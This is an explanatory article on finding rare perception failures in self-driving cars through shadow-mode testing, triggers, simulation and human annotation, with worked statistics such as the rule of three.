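# Finding rare perception failures in autonomous driving: shadow mode, human annotation and the cost of scale

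## Perception errors and why most cause no crash

An automated vehicle, or self-driving car, is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Engineers usually divide this work into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning what to do, and acting through the steering, brakes and motor. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) attributes accidents to mistakes in sensing or planning and treats the acting stage as largely understood.

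The perception system belongs to the sensing stage. It turns raw sensor data (camera images, laser scanner (lidar) points and radar returns) into a description of the road. *EMPERROR* (2024), a study of how planners respond to faulty detections, describes each object by its position, heading, dimensions, motion and class, such as car or pedestrian, alongside a map of the fixed layout. A complete system also has to report the state of traffic signals and any lane closures. The system updates this description many times a second, and each update is called a frame.

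### Errors of perception, prediction and planning

A car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic may pull out in front of an approaching van for several reasons. If the perception system fails to report the van, the cause is a perception error. If the system reports the van correctly but the forecasting software wrongly predicts that it will turn off first, the cause is a prediction error. Perception and prediction may also both be correct, but the planner accepts a gap that is too small.

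The distinction matters because only perception has a ground truth, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE*. A person who looks at the recording can usually tell whether the van was there. A forecast has to cover a range of possible futures, only one of which happens, and a plan can only be judged better or worse against some desired way of driving. Comparison with human annotation is therefore a good way to find perception errors, but not forecasting or planning errors.

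Planners also hit many objects that they have detected. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts the collisions of four research planners on nuScenes, a public set of recorded city drives, by whether the planner had detected the object it hit. For the planner SparseDrive, the object was undetected in 58 of 445 collision samples (13.0%) and detected in 358 (80.4%). The detected share ranged from about 71% to 85% across the four planners. A detected object may still have had the wrong position or speed, so these figures do not show that planning caused four-fifths of the collisions. But searching only for missed objects would have left most of the collisions unexplained.

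### Four types of error

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) sorts the differences between the real scene and the one the perception system reports into false negatives (missed objects), false positives (ghost objects), parameter errors (wrong measurements) and misclassifications (wrong labels).

A miss is a real object or condition that the perception system does not report, such as a stopped car in the lane ahead. A ghost is a reported obstacle that does not exist. For example, the system may mistake a cloud of steam for an obstacle, causing the car to brake hard on an open road.

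In a wrong measurement, the system detects a real object but reports the wrong position, speed or size. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) treats a position error of about 1 m as large enough that an object can be placed in the wrong lane. A speed error makes both the forecast of the object's motion and the calculated safe following distance wrong. Wrong measurements overlap with the other error types, because a large enough position error looks like a miss in one place and a ghost in another.

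A wrong meaning occurs when the system correctly detects something but misinterprets it. It may take a cyclist for a pedestrian, report a red light as green, or detect a row of cones and still mark the lane behind them as open.

The direction of an error also matters for safety. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues at Intel and Mobileye, 2022) separates errors that overstate the danger from errors that understate it. The system overstates the danger when it reports a ghost or places a car too near, and understates it when it misses an object or places a car too far away. In the paper's test for one car following another, an error understates the danger if the reported gap is larger than the required safe gap but the real gap is smaller. A missed car counts as infinitely far away.

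### Why most errors do no harm

Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, either by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by suppressing a necessary one. Many errors do neither. For example, a falsely detected object in a neighbouring lane, outside the car's path, may trigger no action. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, note that missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while missing a distant one is benign.

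Some errors even strengthen the planner's preference for the right choice. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a car that must either brake hard or drive on towards a traffic cone. Given the true information, the car has a one-in-three chance of clearing the cone if it drives on, but braking is still the better choice because a collision is so much worse than hard braking. The car brakes either way, but the faulty perception output makes a collision look almost certain, so the planner favours braking by a wider margin.

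Even a miss directly ahead needs a dangerous moment before it can do damage. If the missed vehicle is pulling away, nothing happens. Oboril and colleagues put a number on this for lane-following on German motorways, using highD, a set of traffic recordings made by drone. They counted how much of the time a driver was behind a vehicle that was braking, or was less than five seconds from running into a slower one. The share was 30.8% at 80–100 km/h, 17.6% at 100–130 km/h and 11.5% at 130–180 km/h. Weighted by the time that drivers spend in each speed range, the sum is

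0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 ≈ 0.199.

So about one in five severe misses could turn into a collision. The estimate is based on human driving and on the assumption that misses and dangerous moments occur independently. That assumption is doubtful in heavy rain, which can blind sensors and make traffic brake at the same time.

Whether an error causes a crash also depends on how long it lasts. A car that misses an obstacle for one frame brakes a fraction of a second late and makes up for it by braking a little harder. Most systems also contain a tracker, software that follows an object from frame to frame and keeps it on the list for a while after detection fails. Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested a real driving system in a detailed simulator as it approached a stationary car. At the worst point of the approach, they deleted the detection of that car for a set number of consecutive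 frames, with 100 trials for each number. The tracker alone could cover a gap of nine frames. There were no collisions with 23 deleted frames, but the system crashed in 17% of trials with 24 and in every trial with 27. These results come from one system in one scenario, but they show that a few more missed frames can turn a harmless error into a certain crash.

Piazzoni and colleagues found something similar in simulated car-following with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much stronger effect.

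Short lapses are not always harmless, though. In another of their tests, the system detected a pedestrian in every frame but kept losing the track, so each detection could count as a new object. As the chance of losing the track approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict that the paths would cross and did not brake. They compare this with the March 2018 crash in which an experimental automated vehicle killed a pedestrian. The planner needs a speed estimate to predict that a crossing pedestrian will enter the vehicle's path, whereas a car ahead is already in it.

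Other sensors catch some of the remaining errors. According to *PEM* (2023), a study of how to model perception errors for virtual testing, perception usually works better where the fields of view of several sensors overlap, because the system can combine their signals. This gives less protection when the sensors fail at the same time.

Other drivers can also prevent a crash. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, the driver ahead may accelerate or change lane. When a ghost makes the car brake, the driver behind may have left enough room. Oboril and colleagues estimate that a ghost lasting one second at 130 km/h can cause a collision with severe injuries only if the car behind follows at less than 20 m.

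### What crashes and disengagements reveal

Crash counts include only the errors that get through all of these filters. Oboril and colleagues estimate from 2019 accident statistics that human drivers on German motorways have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. When the same team ran a lidar-based object detector over 1.4 hours of recordings, they found three misses that could have led to a collision of that severity. They assumed the worst case, a stationary vehicle ahead and a car at the speed limit, and a commercial system with several kinds of sensor should do far better than a single academic detector. Still, the detector made such an error about every half hour, while human drivers have a severe accident about once in fifteen years of non-stop driving.

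Disengagements, in which a human safety driver takes over because the car was about to do something unsafe, are more frequent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a developer can go long stretches without one by testing on easy roads, and that near-accidents are probably a bad guide to accidents in rare, difficult cases. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) also observe in *Failing to Learn* that safety drivers notice ghosts because the car stops or swerves for nothing, while misses go unnoticed unless somebody labels the images. They add that the leading detectors of the time made many more misses than ghosts. A disengagement log therefore over-represents the less common type of error.

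Both counts also register an error late, because it adds to them only when it occurs in a dangerous situation. By then, every car with the same software may have been making that error for months.

### Sensitivity and precision

Developers need a better way to find errors than waiting for crashes. They use triggers, which are automatic rules or models that flag a clip (a short recording, usually a few seconds long) for review. Two numbers describe how well a trigger works. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and precision is the share of flagged clips that contain a real failure.

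Suppose that 50 out of 10,000 clips contain a failure, and that a trigger flags 200 clips, 40 of them correctly. Its sensitivity is 40/50, or 80%, and its precision is 40/200, or 20%. Precision is easy to measure because reviewers look at the 200 flagged clips anyway, but sensitivity is hard to measure because the ten missed failures are among 9,800 clips that nobody has opened. A trigger that flagged only crashes would have a sensitivity close to zero, because very few perception failures cause one.

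### The rule of three

What follows if a search finds no failure at all? The rate is not zero, but there is a limit to how high it can plausibly be. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial, and let n trials be independent of each other. The probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with the clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

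(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The approximation is good for n above 30.

If each hour of driving counts as one trial, 10,000 hours without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/10,000, or one failure in about 3,300 hours. Fewer hours would give a higher limit. If the failure in question is a severe crash, a system with this record could still be nearly forty times worse than human drivers on German motorways. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has about a 37% chance of driving 10,000 hours without a failure.

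The rule is familiar in drug safety, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Researchers there also apply it to subgroups, and doing the same for driving gives much looser limits for rare conditions. If only 100 of the 10,000 hours were in snow, the limit for snow is 3/100 per hour, compared with 3/10,000 overall.

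*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, adds that readers told of zero events should ask how thorough the search was. The same question applies to perception failures. If a search finds each failure with probability s (its sensitivity), the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s). At a sensitivity of 20%, finding no failures in 10,000 hours rules out only rates above one failure in about 670 hours.

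### Why consecutive frames are not independent trials

The rule requires independent trials, so the 36,000 frames from an hour of driving at ten frames a second can't simply be counted as 36,000 trials. Neighbouring frames show the same objects in the same light. Salay and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car whose reflective surface disturbs the measurement of its position. The surface stays the same from one frame to the next, so the error persists. Errors due to rain or snow may come and go more randomly, and Salay and colleagues accept that these might be treated as independent.

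In the recordings that Oboril and colleagues analysed, the frames with severe misses were clustered, with three misses accounting for all 17 such frames out of 25,200. If errors had been independent from frame to frame, almost all 17 would have been isolated. Their model nevertheless counts each frame as a new situation, so its error rate is nearly six times what it would be if each miss were counted once. They acknowledge that one miss of 500 frames and a hundred misses of five frames each give the same error rate over 1,000 frames, though the practical difference is large.

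Dependence between frames also makes a check that finds no misses look more conclusive than it is. If annotators check 3,000 independent frames and find no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is one in 1,000. If the frames instead come from ten 30-second clips, each showing much the same vehicles throughout, the sample is closer to ten trials. The shortcut is too rough for n = 10, and the full equation gives an upper limit of 26% of clips.

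Assuming that errors in different frames are independent distorts the estimated risk of a long detection gap most of all. A detector that misses 10% of frames independently would miss 24 in a row with a probability of 10⁻²⁴. A single persistent cause, such as an odd paint finish or an unusual load on a trailer, can produce all 24 misses in one encounter. It is therefore better to count clips or encounters than frames, though even clips repeat one another when they come from the same car on the same commute.

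### The order of the work

Developers first run the software in shadow mode, where it processes live sensor data while a human or another system drives, and the car logs its outputs without acting on them. Next they select clips, because there is too much footage for people to annotate all of it. One car has several cameras that each take tens of images a second, and a city may have hundreds of such cars. Human annotators then mark what the raw sensor data in the selected clips show. Developers compare these marks with the logged outputs to find misses, ghosts, wrong measurements and wrong meanings. Finally, they estimate how many failures remain in the unselected clips.

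## Running a system in shadow mode

Shadow mode shows developers what new software would have reported or done on real roads, and the software's mistakes cannot hurt anyone. German researchers call the method silent testing. According to *Verification and validation*, a web page on engineer Cheng Wang's research, the software under test can also be just one part of a driving system. A developer can therefore test a perception system without a planner.

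Some engineers use "shadow driving" to mean the opposite of shadow mode. In SAE's *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!* (2019), the term means that a human lets go of the steering wheel and watches while the system under test drives.

Suppose a car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h. Forty metres ahead, a woman in a dark coat stands at the kerb beside a parked van, waiting for the car to pass. The driver sees her and rightly keeps the same speed. A new perception system, running in shadow mode, does not report her.

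The miss does no harm, because she stays where she is. If she had stepped out when the car was 40 m away, moderate braking of 2.4 m/s² would have stopped it in time. But if the system had first reported her at 10 m, the car would have hit her at about 21 km/h, even with immediate emergency braking at 8 m/s². The developers therefore want to find this miss, although nothing in the drive draws attention to it.

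### The equipment in the car

The software under test receives the same camera, lidar and radar data as it would if it were driving, but its commands go to a log instead of to the steering, brakes or motor. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, describes the result as a virtual automated vehicle that runs in parallel with the real one and makes its own decisions.

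Each output needs a time stamp that shows when the sensors took the measurement, because the scene changes while the software processes the frame. If processing takes a tenth of a second, an oncoming car with a closing speed of 100 km/h will be 2.8 m nearer when the output appears. Comparing the output with a frame captured at that later moment would make it look as if the perception system had misplaced the car by 2.8 m.

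The computer cannot keep everything, so it writes the latest data to a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which each new frame overwrites the oldest. A 30-second buffer at ten frames a second has 300 slots, and frame 301 replaces frame 1. The buffer is necessary because a trigger usually fires after the frames that matter. If a driver brakes hard for a pedestrian, the perception system should have reported that pedestrian in frames recorded before the braking. When the trigger fires, the computer records for a few more seconds and then copies the buffer to permanent storage, so the clip contains both the approach and the outcome.

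Developers must also decide what to put in the buffer. A list of detected objects takes up very little space, but it omits the woman at the kerb, so nobody reading it later could discover the miss. Clips must include raw sensor data to reveal misses, which makes them much more expensive to upload and store.

Finally, the car needs a rule for which clips to upload. Most rules compare the shadow system's output with a reference and flag a clip when the two differ. The choice of reference largely determines which errors the developers find.

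### Who drives the car

Wang's design allows either a human or an earlier automated system to drive. When a human drives, the car records steering, braking and acceleration but no list of the objects the driver saw, so nothing in the data shows that the driver in the example saw the woman. A deployed automated system produces an object list in much the same form as the new version's, so a program can match the two lists frame by frame. If the deployed version reports a pedestrian at the kerb and the new version does not, the comparison reveals the difference even though neither version would brake.

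Human drivers take their cars to places where an operator would not yet let an automated system drive. In *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, Wang, Storms and Winner (2022) expect testing to go faster if manufacturers use customers' cars, partly because the customers are driving anyway.

Tesla appears to use both arrangements. At an investor event in April 2019, its chief executive, Elon Musk, indicated that the neural network monitors the road whether Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, is on or off, at least as CleanTechnica's reporter understood him (*Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes*, 2019).

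### Comparison with the driver's actions

Tesla originally planned to use shadow mode more to prove that its system was safe than to find the system's errors, with the human driver as the reference. In October 2016 the company announced that it would put new self-driving hardware into all its cars and run the software in shadow mode first. Chapman (2016), in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*, reported that the system would gather data on when it might have avoided or caused accidents if it had been in control. Musk hoped eventually to show regulators a statistically significant record of avoided crashes, after which Tesla could let the software control the car.

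The news site Teslarati reported that the car would record only the moments when Autopilot would have acted, and compare them with what the driver did. This rule is good at catching false detections. If the software would have braked for a cloud of steam and the driver carried on, the car logs the disagreement. But if the software misses a pedestrian, it would not act, so the car logs nothing. Disengagement logs are also biased towards false detections.

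A developer can add the reverse rule and save a clip whenever the driver brakes or swerves and the software would not have. This rule catches cases where the software misses a pedestrian who steps into the road. It also saves clips of drivers slowing down to look for a parking space or let a passenger out, so its precision may be low. It still does not flag the woman at the kerb, because the driver kept going as she waited, and the software, which had not detected her, would have kept going too.

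Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a car passes 1,000 pedestrians near its path, that the driver brakes or swerves for 20 of them, and that the perception system misses 10, regardless of what the pedestrians do. The expected number of misses that coincide with a driver's reaction is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.2.

Checking against the driver's actions would therefore reveal one miss in 50, a sensitivity of 2%. For every 5,000 pedestrians the car passed, the system would miss 50, and the developers could expect to find one of those misses.

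Timing also complicates the comparison. Two competent drivers may brake half a second apart for the same red light. A rule that counts every such difference as a disagreement will send developers many clips in which nothing went wrong, but one that tolerates differences of two seconds will miss cases where the system detected a pedestrian dangerously late. The driver may also be wrong. If the system would have braked for a pedestrian whom a distracted driver overlooked, the disagreement will look like a false detection until somebody reviews the clip.

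The driver's actions are an inexpensive reference because the car already measures its pedal positions and steering angle. The comparison needs no labels, no second perception system and no human reviewer until a clip arrives.

### Comparison with a deployed version

When the new version shadows an older one, developers can compare what the two perceive. Suppose that among the same 1,000 pedestrians, the old version misses 10 and the new version misses 8, including 6 that both miss. The versions then disagree about 6 other pedestrians, 4 missed only by the old version and 2 missed only by the new one. Developers can spot these 6 disagreements immediately, even if nobody braked for the pedestrians.

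The comparison does not flag the six people whom both versions missed, so it reveals only two of the new version's eight misses. If the two versions made their errors independently, they would both miss a given pedestrian with a probability of 0.01 × 0.008, or an average of 0.08 people in 1,000. The six in this example are 75 times as many. Engineers call these correlated errors, and they are to be expected when most of the new version's training data was also used to train the old one. If that data contained few people in dark coats beside parked vans, both versions are likely to miss the woman.

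A disagreement also doesn't show which version is wrong. When the new version reports a pedestrian and the old one does not, the old version may have missed a person or the new one may have reported someone who isn't there. A person has to check, but only a few clips need review. The main drawback is the computing power the car needs to run two systems at once. The comparison works very well for the narrower task of showing developers, before an update, where the new version has become worse than the software it will replace.

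### Comparison with later frames

At Tesla's April 2019 event, Andrej Karpathy, then in charge of the company's neural networks, described a check that compares a network's predictions with later frames instead of with the driver's reaction. His example was the cut-in, in which a car from a neighbouring lane moves into the gap ahead. The network under test runs in customers' cars and continuously predicts which vehicles are about to cut in. A few seconds later, a program checks whether they did.

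According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019), Tesla runs a network in shadow mode before giving it any control, then switches it on once the company is confident in it. Tesla had put cut-in prediction into its cars about three months before the event. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) still cites two 2019 articles on Tesla's shadow mode, along with the German work on silent testing.

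The check works well for cut-ins because the network forecasts them, and what the other car does next shows whether the forecast came true. It registers both predicted cut-ins that never happened and actual cut-ins that the network failed to predict. A single case proves little, though, because a forecast that gives a cut-in a 70% probability may be good even if the other car stays in its lane. The developers have to collect many such forecasts and see whether about 70% of them came true.

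Later frames can also expose perception errors. Suppose the shadow system first reports the woman at the kerb when the car is 10 m away. Pedestrians do not move far in two seconds, so she was probably near the same spot when the car was 40 m away. A program can go back through the buffer and mark the frames in between, which cover just over two seconds, as a probable miss. Similarly, an object that the system reports at 40 m but that disappears as the car gets closer was probably a false detection.

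Both inferences can fail. The woman may have stepped out from behind the van just before the system detected her, so she was not visible in the earlier frames. An object may vanish because a real person walked behind the van. A larger weakness is that the program checks the perception system against that same system's later detections. If the system never detects the woman, the program has nothing to work backwards from, so it finds late detections but not complete misses, which are worse. It also fails to flag a face on a poster that the system mistakes for a pedestrian at every distance.

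The cost is low, because the car can do the whole comparison itself and upload only the clips that fail it.

### Offboard models and human annotation

A developer who uploads the raw sensor data can run a second, stronger perception model on it. This offboard model can be much larger than an onboard one because it does not have to produce an output within a tenth of a second, and it can use all the frames in the clip at once. It might recognise the woman clearly at 8 m, track her back through the earlier frames, and place her at the kerb in the frame taken at 40 m, even though the onboard model never detected her. Comparing the two outputs would then reveal a complete miss that later frames alone could not.

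The offboard model is still limited by its training data and the sensors. If its developers never labelled a certain kind of object, it may miss that object in every frame, even with extra computing power. When both models learned from the same examples, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. The developer pays for uploading and computing, but pays for human time only when someone has to resolve a disagreement.

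That saving matters at the scale at which some companies work. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that Tesla put one training set through the shadow-mode loop seven times, producing one million 10-second videos with six billion labelled objects. At one second per object, a single annotator working day and night would need about 190 years to label them. Karpathy therefore stressed automatic labelling.

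Human annotation is the only one of these references that does not depend on a driver's reaction or another model's detection. An annotator sees the woman beside the van and marks her position. The shadow system detected nobody there, so the comparison records a miss, even though the driver kept going, the older version also missed her, and she never moved. The same procedure reveals ghosts, wrong measurements and wrong meanings.

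Annotators make mistakes, and they cannot mark what the sensors did not record, such as a child completely hidden by the van. They are also expensive, so developers can afford to send them only a small share of all clips. Annotation would reveal that the system missed the woman at the kerb, but if the driver did not brake and both versions agreed, no trigger saved the clip. It reaches an annotator only if some other rule selects it or if the developers also save clips at random.

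### The open-loop problem

All these references use a drive that the software under test did not influence. Engineers call such a test open-loop because the software's outputs never feed back into the scene. In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move the car, and the car's new position determines what the sensors record next.

Suppose the shadow system detects an object that isn't there and would brake at 3 m/s², while the real driver continues at a steady 50 km/h. A car controlled by the software would be 1.5 m behind the real one after one second, 6 m behind after two and 13.5 m behind after three. The recorded images would therefore no longer match the view from that car. Other people might also have behaved differently. The driver behind might have braked, and a pedestrian at the kerb might have started to cross because the car was slowing.

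*Tesla's simulator is not that important to them, they say*, a blog post on the 2019 event, therefore qualifies its praise for Tesla's approach. A fleet of 400,000 customer cars lets the company try new software in real situations, "though mainly in an instantaneous way". The developers can see what the software would do at one moment, but not where a series of its decisions would lead. This weakens the 2016 plan in particular. To count an accident as avoided, Tesla would have to know what would have happened if the software had braked, which no sensor recorded.

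### Simulating what would have happened

Engineers have tried to close the loop by letting a virtual car act on the software's decisions. Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner proposed one such method, called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO). *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021), a review of ways to find test scenarios for city driving, lists its four modules. One compares the path of the human-driven car with that of the virtual car, another corrects the virtual world, a third assesses how dangerous the virtual car's behaviour was, and the last saves the scenario.

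The virtual car starts at the same position and speed as the real one and then follows its own decisions. Once the two separate, the sensor data have to be adjusted, because the sensors measure distances from the real car. If the virtual car is 6 m behind, a pedestrian 20 m ahead of the real car has to be 26 m ahead of the virtual one. Wang's thesis makes this adjustment with a coordinate transformation. It also defines a virtual car's lifetime, which is how long it runs before the computer discards it, and the birth cycle, which sets how often a new one starts. A longer lifetime relies more on simulation and less on what the sensors recorded, but a short one may end before a bad decision leads to a collision.

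The transformation corrects positions and distances, but it cannot add anything the sensors did not record. A virtual car a few metres further forward might have had a clear view behind the parked van, while the real sensors recorded only the van's side.

People's reactions are even harder to reconstruct. Suppose the real driver slows down to let the woman cross, and she walks. The virtual car would have kept its speed, so in the simulation it runs her over. If the real car had kept its speed, she would have seen it coming and waited. *A Needle in a Haystack* notes that VAAFO can rate safe behaviour as dangerous even when the perception was consistent, and that people then have to remove these cases by hand.

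Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017) address this problem in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*. Their method infers what the surrounding drivers intend to do, then starts a simulation from the real scene. The simulated traffic reacts to the software under test according to those intentions. They present the method as the first complete solution to the open-loop problem, but they report results only for identifying drivers' intentions and assessing how critical a situation is. Success in these parts of the method does not establish that the simulated reactions match real ones.

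Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may be wrong for the next. Suppose a simulator reproduces the current software's accident probability to within one in a billion. A new version then does something odd with a probability of one in a hundred million, which confuses the human drivers around it and causes a crash. The old version never did this, so the developers had no reason to model how people would respond. The simulator can therefore pass every check against the old version and still fail to predict the new version's accidents. This argument applies to fully artificial simulations and also to VAAFO and the method of Koenig and colleagues, although these two leave less room for error because they start from a real scene and simulate only a few seconds.

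Experiments so far have shown that the method can work, but not how often. Wang, Storms and Winner built triggers from an index of how critical a situation is and applied them to two simulated cases and one real one. The triggers found critical scenarios, but three cases are too few to estimate their sensitivity.

In *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles*, Wang, Storms and colleagues (2024) extended the method to perception. They tested lane-marking detection software on adversarial images, which are altered to cause errors, and their metrics identified the failures. Deliberately altered images may differ from the failures that occur on the road, so this result is weak evidence of how many road failures the metrics would catch. In field experiments, the team had pedestrians cross a road at different levels of danger and ran several virtual cars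 at once, each with a different starting state. This let them test many variations of one real encounter, which was particularly useful for finding unsafe scenarios in which the system tended to report ghosts, or objects that were not there.

Misses are harder to expose with a virtual car if the simulation contains only the objects that the perception system reported. If the system missed a woman standing at the kerb, the virtual car could drive straight through the place where she was standing, and the simulation would record no collision. To show that missing her was dangerous, the simulation has to add her from another source, such as later frames, an offboard model or an annotator.

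### Whether recorded driving is enough to test perception

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept the open-loop objection for planning but largely reject it for perception. They argue that every change to the planner requires new driving data because other road users respond to what the car does. Perception, in their view, can be validated offline on large sets of recordings with ground truth. They concede in a footnote that the car's actions might change the distribution of what it sees, and propose data augmentation to address this. Developers would alter recorded data to produce views the car did not have, for example by shifting an image as if the car were half a metre further left.

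The argument is sound for finding errors. A perception system given the same sequence of images produces the same output whoever is steering. The woman is in the recorded frames, so failing to report her is a miss whether or not the software would have slowed down. But the argument depends on having ground truth, so it supports shadow mode combined with annotation, but not comparison with the driver's actions.

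Estimating how often the system will fail is more difficult, because the failure rate depends on which views occur. Suppose that a system misses 5% of pedestrians when the car is driving very close to the kerb and 1% otherwise. Human drivers are that close 2% of the time, and the software, if it were driving, would be there 10% of the time. The miss rates are

human driving: 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.08%

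software driving: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.40%.

The recordings understate the miss rate by almost a quarter. The developers can correct this by giving the kerbside clips more weight, if they know how the software would drive and have enough of those clips. If human drivers never drive that close, there are no clips to reweight. Data augmentation can fill small gaps of this kind. It is less convincing for a car that has stopped in a motorway lane for an object that isn't there, with traffic approaching from behind at 130 km/h, because few human drivers will have recorded anything similar.

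The car's speed also affects how many chances the perception system has to detect the woman. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 40 m to her in 2.9 seconds and records 29 frames. If a cautious human driver slows to 30 km/h, the car takes 4.8 seconds and records 48 frames. If the software would not have slowed down, the recording gives it 19 more chances than it would have had. Developers can remove some frames to imitate the faster approach, but they have to know that the difference exists.

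Recordings also cannot show how much harm a perception error would do. Czarnecki and Kuwajima could measure how long a detection gap their test car could have without crashing only because they used a simulator, in which late braking changed the rest of the approach. Open-loop data can show that a system missed the woman for 24 frames, but a closed-loop test is needed to show whether that would have led to a collision.

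Even with these limits, the difference between perception and planning lets developers run every new version of a perception system over the same recordings and score it against the same annotation, so they pay for the human work only once. But they may gradually tune the software to those particular clips. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn of the same danger in tests built on fixed scenarios, where software may learn to pass the test without becoming better at driving. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new recordings and people to annotate them.

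## Annotating raw sensor data and scoring the system against it

Annotators use the camera images and lidar points together to draw a three-dimensional box around each object, and a program matches these boxes with the system's output. Choices in both steps change how many missed objects and false detections the developers count. Hoss (2023) lists these choices in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* and observes that test teams scatter them across labelling instructions, manuals and source code, or never write them down.

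### From a recording to labelled objects

Annotation starts with written rules. They define the classes, including whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. They also specify which objects annotators may leave out, which parts of an object belong inside the box, such as an open car door, and how to handle a person half hidden by a van. Without such rules, two careful annotators would label the same scene differently, and the differences would later look like errors of the perception system.

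The rules usually limit the area too. Hoss gives the example of ignoring everything more than 20 m from any road surface, but warns that a pedestrian beyond that limit may be running towards the junction.

Each box has a centre, a length, width and height, and a heading. The Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection from the robotaxi company Waymo, has 1,150 lidar recordings of about 20 seconds each, labelled at ten frames per second. A car that stays in view for a whole recording therefore needs about 200 boxes. The annotator gives them all the same identity number, which links them into a track. If the annotator places some of the boxes, software can fill in the others by interpolation.

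Annotators can also look at earlier and later frames. A car 70 m away may return only a few lidar points, too few to show how long it is. Once the recording car has driven past it, the points cover its whole side, and the annotator can copy the length back to the earlier frames. Like an offboard model, an annotator can trace the woman at the kerb back from a frame where she is close to one where she is far away.

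This creates a difficulty if the parked van hid her for part of that time. If an annotator marks her in those frames, the perception system is scored as missing her even though the van was in the way. Hoss leaves it to the test team to decide whether that is fair. The team might expect a system to keep tracking a cyclist who disappears behind a truck, or to detect the cyclist with radar beams that pass under the truck. If the planner already assumes that somebody may be hidden there, the team can exclude the case.

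Annotations made from the test car's own recordings test only the software. Recordings from a drone overhead would also show what the car's sensors missed, but the drone has a different view, and its positions have to be converted to the car's coordinates. A small angle error in that conversion becomes a large position error far from the sensor.

For difficult clips, two or more people label each one separately. A program lists the differences, and a more experienced annotator settles them by going back to the recording and the rules, a step called adjudication. Hoss also recommends checking a sample of labels against a more accurate reference, so that the team knows how often its ground truth is wrong.

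### Labelling without seeing the system's output

Correcting boxes that a model has drawn takes less work than drawing every box by hand. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), which describes Waymo's automatic labelling, suggests using its labels this way to speed up human annotation. But starting from a model's boxes is a poor way to find missed objects.

When annotators correct boxes drawn by the system, a false detection appears as a box around nothing, and they delete it. A missed object has no box, so to find a woman at the kerb whom the system missed, the annotator has to search the scene as thoroughly as if no boxes had been drawn. The boxes were supposed to save that work. Small position errors also tend to survive. A box 40 cm too far away looks acceptable, so the annotator leaves it, and comparing the system's output with the annotation later shows zero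 error.

For example, suppose version A of the system misses 100 pedestrians in a set of clips. Annotators who start from an empty scene mark 95 of them, while annotators who correct version A's output mark 60. Measured against the corrected labels, version A appears to have missed only 60 pedestrians. If version B then detects all 100, its 40 correct detections of unlabeled pedestrians are scored as false positives.

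The size of this effect in practice is an open question. The relabelling studies of Waymo's data compare people with models, not people who start from an empty scene with people who correct a model's boxes. A developer could measure the effect by giving the same clips to two groups of annotators, one starting with no boxes and the other with boxes for all but a few known objects. The bias would be the difference in how many of those few objects each group marked.

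Annotators can first label a clip without seeing the system's output, then compare their labels with it to find objects they missed. If the team saves both versions of the labels, it can check whether annotators added real objects or deleted correct labels because the system disagreed. If two passes are too expensive for every clip, the team can use them only for the clips that test the system and have annotators correct machine-made labels for the training clips.

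### Matching reports to labels

A program now has two lists of boxes and must match the ones that mark the same object. One common measure is intersection over union, which is the volume two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

The same position error reduces overlap more for small objects than for large ones. If the system places a 4.5 m car 30 cm too far forward, its box and the correct one share 4.2 m of a combined 4.8 m, an overlap of 88%. For a pedestrian in a box 60 cm long, the same error leaves 30 cm of a combined 90 cm, or 33%. Waymo's labelling experiments therefore used minimum overlaps of 70% for vehicles and 50% for pedestrians, as well as stricter minimums of 80% and 60%.

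The nuScenes benchmark avoids this problem by measuring the distance between the centres of the boxes. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of 2 m and points out that an object reported 2.1 m from its true position counts as a miss, even though a real planner might cope with the error. It is more worrying that the program still records a detection if the system reports the woman 1.9 m from where she stands, which may place her behind the van.

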